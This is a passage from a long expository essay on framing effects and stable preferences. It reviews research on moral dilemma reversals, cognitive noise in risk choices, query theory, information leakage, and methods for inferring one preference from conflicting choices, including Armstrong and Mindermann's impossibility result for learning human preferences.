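Half of the ratings changed, but only about one verdict in seven reversed. The reversals averaged 3.6 points out of a possible 6, so they were not just small movements around the middle of the scale. Over half of the participants reversed at least one verdict, but only about 5 percent reversed more than two. Demaree-Cotton had worried that a fifth of people might be swayed by every frame while the rest were unaffected. The pattern of reversals makes it unlikely that ordinary instability comes from a small group of unstable people, although it does not directly measure susceptibility to frames.

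Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong considered several explanations for why people's ratings changed. One was that sacrificial dilemmas might be unusually hard, but the correlation between the two sets of ratings (.66) was similar to those for other moral questionnaires, including ones that ask about general principles. Another was that people might have become more confident the second time and given more extreme ratings, but among ratings that changed and stayed on the same side of the midpoint, only 45 percent became more extreme, about what chance would produce.

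The most important possibility was that people had thought about the dilemmas and changed their minds for good reasons. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 participants back for a third round. A reasoned change of mind should usually last, but people who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds were more likely than others to reverse it between the second and third. Measures of open-mindedness and reflective thinking hardly predicted who would change. About 16 percent of participants said they had changed their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. People don't always know why they changed an answer, so self-reports are weak evidence, but all three tests suggest that most of the changes were not reasoned.

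The rest is some mixture of measurement error, of the kind Achen estimated in political surveys, and influences such as mood or tiredness. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not test these. Zaller and Feldman's theory also predicts repeated reversals for people with strong considerations on both sides, who may think of different ones each week.

### Do moral feelings attach to descriptions?

Daniel Kahneman went further than Sinnott-Armstrong in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, arguing that moral feelings attach to descriptions of reality rather than to reality itself. On this view, people have no underlying preference in the disease problem for a frame to distort.

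Kahneman used an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. When a tax system is described as giving families with children a reduction, most people reject a larger reduction for rich parents than for poor ones. When it is described as taking a family with children as the standard and charging childless households extra, most people also reject a surcharge that is as large for the poor as for the rich. But the reduction and the surcharge are the same sum of money, so anyone who wants poor parents to get at least as large a reduction as rich ones must also want the childless poor to pay at least as large a surcharge as the childless rich. People want to favour the poor under both descriptions, and that wish does not determine which tax table they should prefer.

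The philosophers' answers to the disease problem are strong evidence for Kahneman's view. They had long training in argument and many knew about the effect, yet the wording still shifted their choices by 47 percentage points. If they had a settled view about risking lives, neither expertise nor a brief pause for reflection helped them find it.

Newer experiments have found that moral judgments can change with the method used to elicit them, as well as with wording. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with 719 people, comparing directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person to save a few. People who judged the acts separately rated the direct killing as worse, but people who judged them together rated it as better. Some participants did a matching task similar to the one used in earlier experiments on road safety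 programmes. People favoured the direct killing more often when they matched the two acts than when they chose between them or rated them. These reversals also appeared when the same people did both tasks. Landy and colleagues took the results as support for the view that people construct at least some moral judgments when asked.

Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found something similar with a more realistic topic. Participants compared a more effective treatment with one that gave patients a better quality of life. They gave more priority to effectiveness in matching than in choosing or rating, and more when judging the treatments together than one after the other. As with bets, however, some of the methods may be distorting a stable ranking.

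Other results count against Kahneman's claim in its general form. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants answered a second disaster problem, having already answered one with the opposite wording, their choices moved towards those of people who had read that opposite wording first. This should not have happened if each description simply produced its own feeling. Some participants may have just repeated their previous answer. Others presumably noticed that the two problems were alike and tried to be consistent, which would mean they were responding to the facts behind the wording.

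The facts of a case also mattered more than the order in which cases were presented. In the 2015 study, participants rated pushing a man to his death 1.6 points worse on average than diverting the trolley. Changing the order moved the average rating for diverting the trolley by 1 point and the rating for pushing by 0.3. Even if the share of verdicts that depend on framing is somewhat higher than Demaree-Cotton's average of 20 percent, most people's verdicts in these experiments depended on what happened in the story.

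### Where a stable moral value is plausible

Judgments are most stable for acts that most people firmly reject. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argued that order affects only judgments of acts people normally accept, and only when the dilemma just before involved an act they reject. In their experiment, 32 percent of participants said it was wrong to divert the trolley when the dilemmas began with the most acceptable act, and 68 percent did when they began with the least acceptable. For pushing the man, the figures were 76 and 80 percent. Each group had only 25 people, and the rule has exceptions, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman's much larger study found a small effect of order on judgments of pushing the man. But in both studies, order had a larger effect on judgments of diverting the trolley.

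Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's most stable case fits the same pattern. Only 8 percent of people reversed their verdict on Transplant, in which a surgeon could kill one person and use the organs to save five. Demaree-Cotton also cites research outside ethics that found weak or no framing effects when people had strong attitudes or a personal stake. Therefore, probably no wording would persuade many people to approve of torturing a child, although experimenters have mostly studied hard and unusual dilemmas rather than such clear cases.

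A stable verdict could still be constructed. If nearly everything that comes to mind about killing a patient for organs counts against it, people will reach the same conclusion whenever they think about it, however it is framed and whether or not they had already stored an answer. In the disease problem and Switch, there are serious considerations on both sides, and a change of wording or order can change the verdict. The case for a stable value is weakest there, especially for the disease problem, where even people who claimed a stable opinion showed the usual effect.

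People also seem able to hold a stable verdict without a stable view of how bad an act is. In the Footbridge dilemma, 90 percent of participants did not cross the midpoint of the scale from one week to the next, but 48 percent changed their rating.

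## 2003 to 2026: How a frame changes an answer

Someone who is sure that an act is wrong, but rates it 5 one week and 6 the next, may have only a rough sense of how wrong it is. People's sense of number is similarly rough. When they estimate how many dots are in a cloud, their answers vary from one glimpse to the next. They also overestimate small numbers of dots and underestimate large ones, and the point where they switch depends on the range of numbers in the experiment. Their estimates seem to lean towards the numbers they have come to expect. Some economists think people evaluate options in much the same way, which would explain how random imprecision can produce a consistent framing effect.

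### A rough sense of value

Imagine that an option's true value to someone is 60 out of 100, but that their impression of it is imprecise. It makes sense for them to combine this impression with whatever the context leads them to expect. If *v* is the true value, *d* is the value that the context suggests and *λ* is the weight on the impression, their average answer is

$$\bar{y} = \lambda v + (1-\lambda)\,d$$

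If one frame suggests a value of 80, another suggests 40, and the person's own impression averages 60, the answers average 70 and 50 when the impression gets half the weight. They average 62 and 58 when it gets nine tenths. The frame shift comes from noise in the impression, so a more precise impression will shrink it, but asking again will not remove it.

The best weight depends on how the noise compares with the range of values the person expects. If the impression has a standard deviation of *ν* and the expected values have a standard deviation of *σ*, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

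$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}$$

The table shows what happens when *σ* is 10 points.

| Noise in the impression | Weight on the impression | Average answer, frame suggesting 80 | Average answer, frame suggesting 40 | Spread of repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 points | 0.9 | 62 | 58 | 3 points |
| 10 points | 0.5 | 70 | 50 | 5 points |
| 30 points | 0.1 | 78 | 42 | 3 points |

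The person in the bottom row answers as steadily as the person in the top row, but only by mostly repeating what the frame suggests. Their true value of 60 barely affects the answer, so they would be hard to tell apart from someone who has no value for the option and takes one from the context.

This kind of noise can also reverse a ranking. If a second option has a true value of 65 but the person's impression of it is vaguer, with a weight of 0.5, its average rating will be 72.5 under the first frame and 52.5 under the second. An option with a true value of 60 and a weight of 0.9 will average 62 under the first frame and 58 under the second. So the person will, on average, rate the vaguer option higher under the first frame but lower under the second, even though its true value is higher.

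### Noise and caution about small bets

People often turn down small bets with favourable odds. Economists usually explain caution about risk by saying that an extra dollar matters less to people who have more dollars, but a small bet changes a person's wealth too little for this to explain the caution. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2020) attributes it to noise in how people perceive sums of money. The paper assumes that people represent a sum by its logarithm plus a random error, as they seem to do with numbers of dots, and then adjust their estimate towards the sums they expect.

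Adjusting impressions of sums towards a typical sum makes the ratios between them seem smaller. If the impression has a weight of 0.9, a sum twice as large as another seems only about 1.87 times as large (2 to the power of 0.9). A 50 percent chance of $20 then seems slightly worse than a sure $10, even to someone who only wants to earn as much as possible on average.

Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 20 Columbia University students, who each made several hundred choices between a sure sum and a 58 percent chance of a sum up to four times as large. The sure sum ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the amounts and odds were awkward numbers, to discourage exact calculation. If the model is right, only the ratio between the two sums should affect how often people take the bet. This roughly held, except when the sure sum was $31.40. Students who chose more randomly also tended to be more cautious,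 as they should be if the same noise causes both. A model that adds random error to a settled attitude to risk gives no reason to expect this connection.

The students always saw the same kind of description, so the experiment shows how noise can create a bias but not that noise causes framing effects. A later paper, *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022), is more closely related to elicitation. It shows that in a noise model the size of the stakes should affect prices more than choices. Slovic and colleagues had found this pattern in their experiments on preference reversals, where neither compatibility nor prominence obviously explained it.

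### Asking people how unsure they are

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, measured imprecision by asking people about it. In their main experiment on risk, 500 participants priced lotteries and then said how certain they were that each lottery's value to them lay within 50 cents of the price they had given. They expressed some doubt about 83 percent of the prices.

The more people doubted their own prices, the less those prices depended on the odds. By Enke and Graeber's estimates, someone with no doubt would price a 90 percent chance of $20 at about $17.10 and a 10 percent chance at about $5.40. Someone who saw a 50 percent chance that their price was off would give prices of $13.60 and $7.20. The doubtful person would therefore seem more cautious than others about likely gains and more willing to gamble on unlikely ones, without having any special taste for caution or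 risk.

Enke and Graeber tested whether difficulty causes this pull towards the middle by giving a random half of the participants lotteries with the odds written as arithmetic problems, such as (7 × 6 ÷ 2 − 11) percent instead of 10 percent. These participants became less certain, and their prices moved further towards the middle.

A frame would have to change the starting point as well as the uncertainty. In a 2019 version of the paper, Enke and Graeber also manipulated the starting point, which they call the mental default. The 2023 paper has no theory of where the default comes from, and this is a serious gap. If two frames produce defaults of 80 and 40, average answers of 70 and 50 imply a weight of one half on the default and a true value of 60. But if the defaults are really 90 and 50, the same answers and weight imply a true value of 50. Enke and Graeber mention one idea, that people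 start by treating all the listed possibilities as equally likely. In that case, splitting one possibility into two would move the default.

The same averages would appear if people sometimes worked out their answer and otherwise picked one at random. In the example with a true value of 60, half the answers might be close to 60 and the other half scattered around 80, for an average of 70. Enke and Graeber accept both interpretations. The distinction matters for recovering a stable value, because on the second interpretation some answers are already accurate and the task is to find them.

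### Lotteries without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, argued that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake about arithmetic value. People typically pay more than the average payoff to get a small chance of a gain or avoid a small chance of a loss, and less than the average when the chance is large. Oprea looked for the same pattern in choices that involved no risk.

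Participants saw 100 boxes, of which, for example, 90 held $25 and 10 held nothing. The lottery paid the contents of one box picked at random, while its "mirror" paid the average of all the boxes, which was $22.50 for certain. Risk preferences could not justify pricing the mirror at any other amount. Yet the usual pattern was about 97 percent as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, was about 80 percent as strong. Oprea also found that switching from a list of choices to a named price changed valuations roughly four times as much as removing the risk did.

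Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, blamed Oprea's result on a confusing design, since 75 percent of participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Simonsohn reported on Data Colada that the median participant among those who made no errors priced the mirrors correctly and showed the usual pattern only for lotteries. In Oprea's data, 21 percent of participants gave incoherent answers, such as pricing 10 percent of $25 above 90 percent of it, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies. Confused people who answer at random will average near the middle of the scale, so they will overprice a mirror worth $2.50 and underprice one worth $22.50.

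In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea answered that the pattern persists in the average prices of participants who made no errors, and that the median summarises their answers poorly. Both sides can be right about the numbers. If the median price is correct and the average is not, a minority must be making large errors in the same direction. In a shorter *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, Oprea denied wanting to replace prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, with "complexity". Prospect theory describes what people do, and researchers have long disagreed about whether this behaviour reflects preferences or mistakes.

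A larger study supports the critics on the main point. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, ran experiments with more than 4,000 people and found that some mistook riskless tasks for risky ones. Most of the matching pattern in the riskless tasks disappeared either when they emphasised the absence of risk or when they looked only at the tasks that people had understood, but people remained cautious about small bets. Confusion therefore seems to explain much of the resemblance between lotteries and mirrors, and some caution about risk is probably a real preference.

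Bernheim and colleagues also question whether low confidence is a good measure of error. People often said they were unsure because the bet might not pay off, because they liked both options about equally, or because they did not know which considerations should count. In their risky choices, low confidence went with stronger responses to changes in the odds and payoffs, whereas a simple pull towards a default should make responses weaker.

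### Separating effort from preference

Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, attribute noise in people's choices both to inattention, which they can reduce with more effort, and to uncertainty about their own preferences, which remains even when they concentrate. They applied this distinction to 1,224 Canadian high school seniors, who had each made 55 choices between lotteries, some in a simple format and others in a more complex one.

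A single number for each student's aversion to risk explained 75 percent of the differences between students' choices on a task in the simple format, but only 20 percent in the complex format. An analyst who ignored inattention in the complex format would misjudge the median student's risk aversion by about 50 percent. Repeating the questions would not correct this bias, because the complex format would discourage effort again.

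The estimates of risk aversion also predicted what the students did in separate tasks with more than two lotteries. This is good evidence that something about a student's attitude to risk lasts from one format to another, but weaker evidence of a precise stable value, because Belzil and Jagelka based their estimates on the assumption that each student has a true preference. They warn against treating every choice as a true preference, but also against concluding from unstable choices that no true preference exists.

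Of the explanations in this section, cognitive noise is the most favourable to a stable underlying value, since it treats answers as varying around one. It predicts that framing effects shrink as people's impressions become more precise, and this is the prediction that could most easily refute it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results are a problem for it because philosophers who claimed a stable opinion or reflected for longer did not show smaller framing effects. Their impressions may still have been vague, but if a philosopher who has studied a problem has such a vague impression of its value that the wording determines the choice, the value does little to explain the answer.

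### The first question people ask themselves

Psychologists have also tried to explain framing by how memory works. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, suggest that people evaluate an option by asking themselves a series of questions, usually without noticing. Someone told to pick a CD might first ask what they like about it, and ask what they dislike only after they run out of good points. If told to reject a CD instead, they would start with what they dislike.

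The order matters because recalling some things makes related things temporarily harder to recall. Weber and Johnson give the example of someone who has just moved house and is about to remember their new telephone number, but forgets it when a clerk reads out the old one. In the same way, answers to the first question about an option can block answers to the second. Zaller and Feldman had argued that survey answers depend on which considerations come to mind. This theory, known as query theory, adds a reason why some considerations don't come to mind.

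The main test concerned the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would give up to get it. In *Aspects of Endowment* (2007), Johnson, Häubl and Keinan compared sellers, who already had a mug, with choosers, who could take either a mug or cash. Choosers said how much cash would be as good as the mug. Both groups would go home with a mug or with money, so they should have named about the same sum. In experiments like this, sellers typically ask for about twice as much as choosers.

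Johnson and colleagues had people list their thoughts while they decided on a price. Sellers tended to think of reasons to have the mug earlier than choosers did. The experimenters then had sellers begin with reasons to keep the mug and choosers with reasons to take the money, and the usual price gap appeared. When both groups listed their reasons in the opposite order, the gap disappeared. Changing the order could also produce a similar gap between people who did not own the object.

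An invented example shows how this could happen. A seller and a chooser have the same eight reasons in memory, four for wanting a mug and four for preferring cash, but neither has a stored price. Each recalls all four reasons for the option they consider first, but only two for the other. They start from $3, add 50 cents for each reason they recall for wanting the mug, and subtract 50 cents for each reason they recall for preferring cash. The seller considers the mug first, recalls four reasons for the mug and two for cash, and asks for $4. The chooser considers cash first, recalls two reasons for the mug and four for cash, and says $2.

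Reversing the order in this example would make the seller say $2 and the chooser $4. In the experiment, the gap closed but did not clearly reverse, so the groups probably differed in more than order, or people only partly followed the instructions. The instructions may also have hinted at an answer, since a seller asked to begin with reasons to take the money might infer that a low price is reasonable. Still, an experiment that changes the order is better evidence than a list of thoughts alone, because people could list thoughts that justify a price they have already chosen.

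Weber and Johnson also drew on studies of priming, in which an incidental cue makes some memories easier to recall. In one study, visitors to an online shop were more likely to choose a comfortable, expensive sofa over a cheaper one if the shop's first page had a background of clouds. The priming evidence has held up less well than the rest of their case. Another study they cite, in which words about old age made people walk more slowly, failed a well-known replication in 2012.

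They call their broader view "preferences as memory". On this view, people store experiences, likes, earlier decisions and the associations between them, rather than finished preferences. They form each answer anew from this material, and the answer depends on which parts of it the question brings to mind. This explains why people can have recognisable tastes for decades and still name different prices for the same mug within an hour.

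It also means that measuring a preference can change it. In research that Weber and Johnson describe, asking people once whether they intended to buy a computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months. If people remember their answer to a question under one frame, that memory can affect how they answer under the second.

The memory account therefore combines parts of both explanations: people construct their answers, but from stable memories. Even if we define a person's true value as the answer they would give after remembering everything relevant, they would still have to decide how much each reason counted.

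If suppressed considerations cause a framing effect, bringing them back should remove it. The effect disappeared when Druckman's participants heard the opposite frame, but it persisted among Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants even when they were told to consider both sides. People may recall fewer considerations when they think of the other side on their own than when they hear someone else present it. However, an effect that survived a full list of reasons on both sides would be strong evidence against query theory.

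### What a frame tells the listener

Frames can also change answers by giving people information. In ordinary conversation, speakers have a reason for choosing one of two equivalent descriptions over the other. In 2003, Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found that people were more likely to call a cup with water up to the middle "half empty" if it had started full than if it had started empty. So a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that the cup used to be full.

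Shlomi Sher and McKenzie tested this with real cups in a 2006 paper. Participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both were half full, and then the experimenter asked for either the half-empty cup or the half-full cup. People who were asked for the half-empty cup were more likely to hand over the one that had started full. Both descriptions were equally true of both cups, but they implied different things about how full the cup had been before. Sher and McKenzie called this information leakage.

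McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, apply the idea to medical treatments. Speakers are more likely to describe a new treatment by its survival rate if more patients survive with it than with the old one. Say, for illustration, that doctors mention survival 80 percent of the time when a treatment is better than the usual one and 40 percent of the time when it is worse, and that a patient starts out thinking that either is equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the treatment is better is

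$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.4} \approx 67\% \text{ after "90 percent survive"}, \qquad \frac{0.2}{0.2+0.6} = 25\% \text{ after "10 percent die"}$$

A patient who prefers a treatment when the doctor describes it in terms of survival is responding sensibly to what that choice of words implies. In experiments reported by McKenzie and colleagues, people thought that a treatment worked better when they heard about survival, and that a basketball player was better when they heard about shots made rather than shots missed. In a 2017 study by Leong and others, preventing these inferences weakened the framing effect, which is evidence that the inferences help cause it.

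The way a question is asked can carry information too. Far more people are registered as organ donors in countries that register them automatically unless they object. Part of the reason may be that people take the automatic option as advice. They have reason to, because when McKenzie and colleagues asked participants to imagine setting the policy, those who favoured donation were much more likely to make registration automatic.

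Even the presence of another option can be informative. In a study by Christopher Hsee, participants proposed salaries for two programmers, one with better grades and the other with more experience in an unfamiliar programming language. People offered more to the one with better grades when judging each candidate alone, but more to the one with more experience when judging them together. Someone who reads that a candidate has written 10 programs in the language may not know whether that is a lot, and learning that the other candidate has written 70 helps them judge.

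McKenzie and colleagues conclude that when descriptions are informative, it is wrong to test rationality by requiring the same preference under every description. They would instead check whether the change in preference matches the change in belief. They accept that people often construct preferences, but deny that this makes the preferences incoherent.

### Is "200 saved" an exact number?

In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), David Mandel tested the old objection that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200". If they also read "400 people will die" as "at least 400", the sure option sounds better in the first version. In his experiments, the framing effect disappeared when the descriptions said "exactly" and returned when they said "at least". Most people who saw the usual wording read the numbers as minimums, and the effect depended strongly on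 how people read them.

Reading the numbers as "at least" cannot be the whole explanation, because part of the effect remained when DeKay used complete descriptions, which left little room for that reading. Mandel's explanation also does not easily account for the people whom Kahneman and Tversky confronted with their own conflicting answers. If they had only misread a number, they could have corrected the mistake and settled on one answer.

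To the extent that a frame works by giving information, its effect is weak evidence about whether people have stable values. Two patients may both want to live as long as possible and differ only in what the doctor's words led them to believe, whether their values are stable or constructed. The evidence does show that some framing effects are not distortions, so a researcher who corrected for them would discard a reasonable inference by the people answering.

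The clearest evidence against this account would be a framing effect among people who know that the frame carries no information, for instance because a coin toss determined the wording. The anchoring experiments with social security numbers come close to this test, but studies of random anchors have had mixed results.

### Reasonable preferences that depend on the frame

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further in *Frame It Again* (2020), arguing that frame-dependent preferences can be rational even when people know that the frames describe the same thing. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his ships and people. He also prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter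 are the same act.

$$\text{following Artemis's will} \succ \text{failing his people} \succ \text{murdering his daughter}$$

If we replace the two descriptions of the sacrifice with one, Agamemnon seems to prefer the sacrifice to failing his people and also to prefer failing his people to the sacrifice. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. He defends them by arguing that each description draws attention to a different reason, and that both reasons are good. Agamemnon has duties to his army as king and to his child as father, and no neutral description makes him feel the full force of both.

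A critic can accept that both duties are real and still reject the conclusion. If each frame brings out something that matters, Agamemnon should consider both together and form one preference about the sacrifice, which he has to do anyway because he must either kill his daughter or spare her. Bermúdez's answer depends on the claim that some values have no common scale, so even a perfectly informed person could remain torn. If Bermúdez is right, such a person has stable duties and attachments but no stable value for the act as a whole.

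This defence is more convincing for Agamemnon than for the disease problem. "Murder" and "obedience" point to different obligations, whereas "200 saved" and "400 dead" point to the same concern for the same 600 people. People who gave conflicting answers to the disease problem also wanted to be consistent, so they did not regard both preferences as reasonable.

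## 2008 to 2026: Inferring one preference from conflicting choices

People who want to be consistent still have to decide which of their conflicting answers to give up. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, illustrate the difficulty with a 1990 experiment on the endowment effect. Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler found that the median value of a coffee mug was $7.12 among sellers, who had just been given one, and $3.12 among choosers, who could take either a mug or money.

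Owning a mug for a few minutes is hardly a good reason to value it more than twice as much, so at least one of the figures seems to be wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Knowing the cause of the gap doesn't settle this either, because if query theory is right, both groups may be leaving out some of their reasons.

Some inconsistent choices have an obvious correction. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when complicated tariffs lead them to pay more than they need to for the same electricity. The tariffs can be ranked by price regardless of the buyer's preferences, but there is no such independent ranking of a mug and $5. Nor is there one for the snacks in a 1998 experiment, in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy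 snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Being hungry today is a poor reason to order a Mars bar for next week, but it doesn't follow that the people who did so truly preferred an apple.

### Why more answers do not help

Ratings under two frames do not determine a stable value without a further assumption. For example, ratings of 70 and 40 fit a stable value of 55 with framing shifts of +15 and −15, or a stable value of 70 with shifts of 0 and −30. Adding frames doesn't help, because each new rating comes with its own unknown shift. With ten frames, there are ten ratings but eleven unknowns, the stable value and the ten shifts.

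Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this result. They were interested in how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skills, biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *π*:

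$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any reward function at all, some planner would turn it into the behaviour that the observer sees. This is true even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help. Take someone who would always ask for $7.12 as a seller and say $3.12 as a chooser. All of these descriptions fit:

| What the person values | How the person decides |
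|---|---|
| The mug, at $7.12 | Well when selling, badly when choosing |
| The mug, at $3.12 | Badly when selling, well when choosing |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule: say $7.12 when selling and $3.12 when choosing |
| Saying exactly these sums in these situations | Perfectly |
| Saying anything other than these sums | As badly as possible |

The last three descriptions are absurd, and scientists usually get rid of absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't work here. They measured the complexity *K* of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any description that fits the behaviour also generates it, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But someone who knows the behaviour can write down the absurd descriptions with almost no extra work, for example by turning "does this" into "wants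 to do this". For some small constant *c*, which depends on the programming language,

$$K(p,R) \;\ge\; K(\pi) - c, \qquad K(\text{absurd description}) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c$$

The absurd descriptions are therefore among the simplest. Every sensible description also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person has the opposite values and is exactly as bad at pursuing them as the original person is good at pursuing theirs.

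Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible descriptions are more complex than absurd ones. One reason they give is that a sensible description has to include a lot of detail about people's biases, such as why an irrelevant number seems to change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Stable values may still exist, but anyone who wants to infer them from behaviour has to assume something, beyond the behaviour itself, about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Asking people doesn't avoid the problem, since an answer is also behaviour, and the listener has to assume that it is honest and well informed. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share such "normative assumptions" and did not learn them from observation alone.

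### What each method assumes

In 2008 the economists Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein proposed recording the frame as part of each choice. An observer who also knows how the frame acts on a fixed preference can then infer something about that preference. For example, a diner might read only the first three dishes on a menu and order the one they like best. If they order the fish, an observer who knows how they choose learns that they prefer it to the other two, but learns nothing about the rest of the menu. Seeing what they order from a reordered menu would reveal more of their ranking.

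This method assumes that the diner has a fixed ranking and that the observer is right about how the diner reads menus. If the diner stopped reading after two dishes, the observer will wrongly conclude that the diner prefers the fish to a third dish that the diner never saw.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to manage with a weaker assumption in 2009. On their approach, one option is better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the frame. Take someone who would give both of the median answers about the mug. For this person the mug is better than $3, and $8 is better than the mug. The method gives no verdict on $5. (The same rule could apply to judgments that people make in parts, by keeping only the verdicts on which every way of dividing the question agrees.)

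Requiring complete agreement may seem too strict, but a majority vote among frames can go wrong in a way that unanimity can't. Suppose that three frames produce these rankings:

$$A \succ B \succ C, \qquad B \succ C \succ A, \qquad C \succ A \succ B$$

If two of three frames put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, majority rule produces a cycle. Requiring unanimity avoids the cycle by leaving all three pairs unranked. However, each additional frame can remove comparisons from the ranking but never restore them, so unanimity gives the least guidance on the choices that depend most on framing.

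Bernheim and Rangel must also assume that what people choose under every frame is better for them. This assumption can fail, as with Cason and Plott's $2 card. A student who mistook the procedure for a first-price auction would have overpriced the card whatever the range of drawn prices. An observer can exclude choices in which people misunderstood their options, as when a visitor to Britain looks the wrong way before crossing the road, but for most framing effects it is much harder to say which choices to exclude.

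In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020), Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck assumed that people who choose the same option under both frames prefer that option. They also assumed that a frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. Under these assumptions, researchers can estimate how many people choose consistently, and what those people prefer, by showing each frame to a different group.

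In the original disease problem, 72 percent of students chose the sure programme under the "saved" wording and 22 percent did under the "die" wording. If no student would have chosen the sure programme only under the "die" wording, then 22 percent would have chosen it under both wordings, 28 percent would have chosen the gamble under both, and 50 percent would have switched. Among the half who would have chosen consistently, 44 percent (22 out of 50) preferred the sure programme.

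Without the assumption about direction, the same figures allow up to 94 percent of students to be switchers. In that extreme case, the consistent 6 percent would all prefer the gamble.

Even the 44 percent figure describes only the students whose choices did not depend on the wording. To apply it to the students who switched, a researcher has to assume that they have similar underlying preferences, perhaps after adjusting for differences in age or education. But people may be consistent because they feel more strongly, and people who switch may have no preference to estimate.

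### Letting people correct themselves

Researchers can point out the inconsistencies in people's choices and let them decide what to change, instead of correcting the choices for them. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) tried this in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* with 596 Cornell students, who made 37 hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The payoffs were the amounts the students could live on each year from age 65.

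The choices came in seven frames. For example, one frame showed a gamble in two stages, each with a 50 percent chance, and another showed the same gamble in a single stage with chances of 25 percent. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, requires people to choose the same way in both. Benjamin and colleagues broke the theory into simple requirements like this one so that students could judge each without a lecture on the theory.

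A computer then found each student's conflicting answers and showed them in pairs. The student could say that it made sense to choose differently in the two situations, or that the choices should be the same, and could then change either answer, both or neither. If a student's preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, the student could rank the options. The computer also showed a quarter of the pairs that already agreed, to measure how often students changed answers without a conflict. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the whole procedure.

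These 237 students revised 46.0 percent of the conflicting pairs to make them agree, but changed only 1.9 percent of the pairs that already agreed. The table gives the share of possible inconsistencies that they showed.

| Stage | All six requirements | One-stage and two-stage gambles | Later choices with and without an earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First session, before reconsidering | 22.4% | 26.1% | 13.9% |
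| First session, after | 11.0% | 10.4% | 17.2% |
| Second session, before reconsidering | 15.1% | 18.3% | 11.8% |
| Second session, after | 8.4% | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Circular preferences fell from 38.1 percent of the possible cases to 5.3 percent. Benjamin and colleagues concluded that most violations of the theory were mistakes.

The requirement in the last column was the exception. Students made the later investment decisions alone in one frame, and in the other as part of a full plan that began with a choice between a safe portfolio and a risky one. Under expected utility theory, the initial safe option should not affect the later decisions. Some students may have disagreed, since a person can care about having given up a sure thing. A simple theory based on this idea, in which people measure later results against the sum they gave up, predicts that they will take more risks in the full plan,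 but about as many students became more cautious as became bolder.

### Does the procedure create the consistency?

Showing people their two conflicting answers side by side may itself lead them to think the answers ought to match. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that their wording added to this problem, because they told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another. They had also given matching options the same letters in different frames.

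Students rarely changed pairs of answers that already agreed, which shows that they didn't revise merely because they had the chance. But nothing on those screens pressed them to change, so the low rate doesn't refute this objection. Their reluctance to revise answers that violated one of the requirements is better evidence against it, since students who simply wanted to look consistent should have brought those answers into line too.

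Comparing the two sessions gives a more direct test. Someone who settles each conflict by arbitrarily picking a side will become consistent within each session, but their final answers in the two sessions will be no more alike than their first answers. If they are instead uncovering a stable preference, they should reach the same final answers both times. Before reconsidering, students made the same choice in both sessions 68.1 percent of the time, compared with 49.2 percent for random answers. After reconsidering, the figure was 72.2 percent.

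This rise is too large to be luck, so the students were probably converging on something. But it is small compared with the almost two-thirds fall in inconsistency. Most of the students saw different sums of money in the second session, which could justify some different choices. Among those who saw the same sums, agreement between sessions rose from 72.5 to 77.7 percent, so more than a fifth of their final choices still differed.

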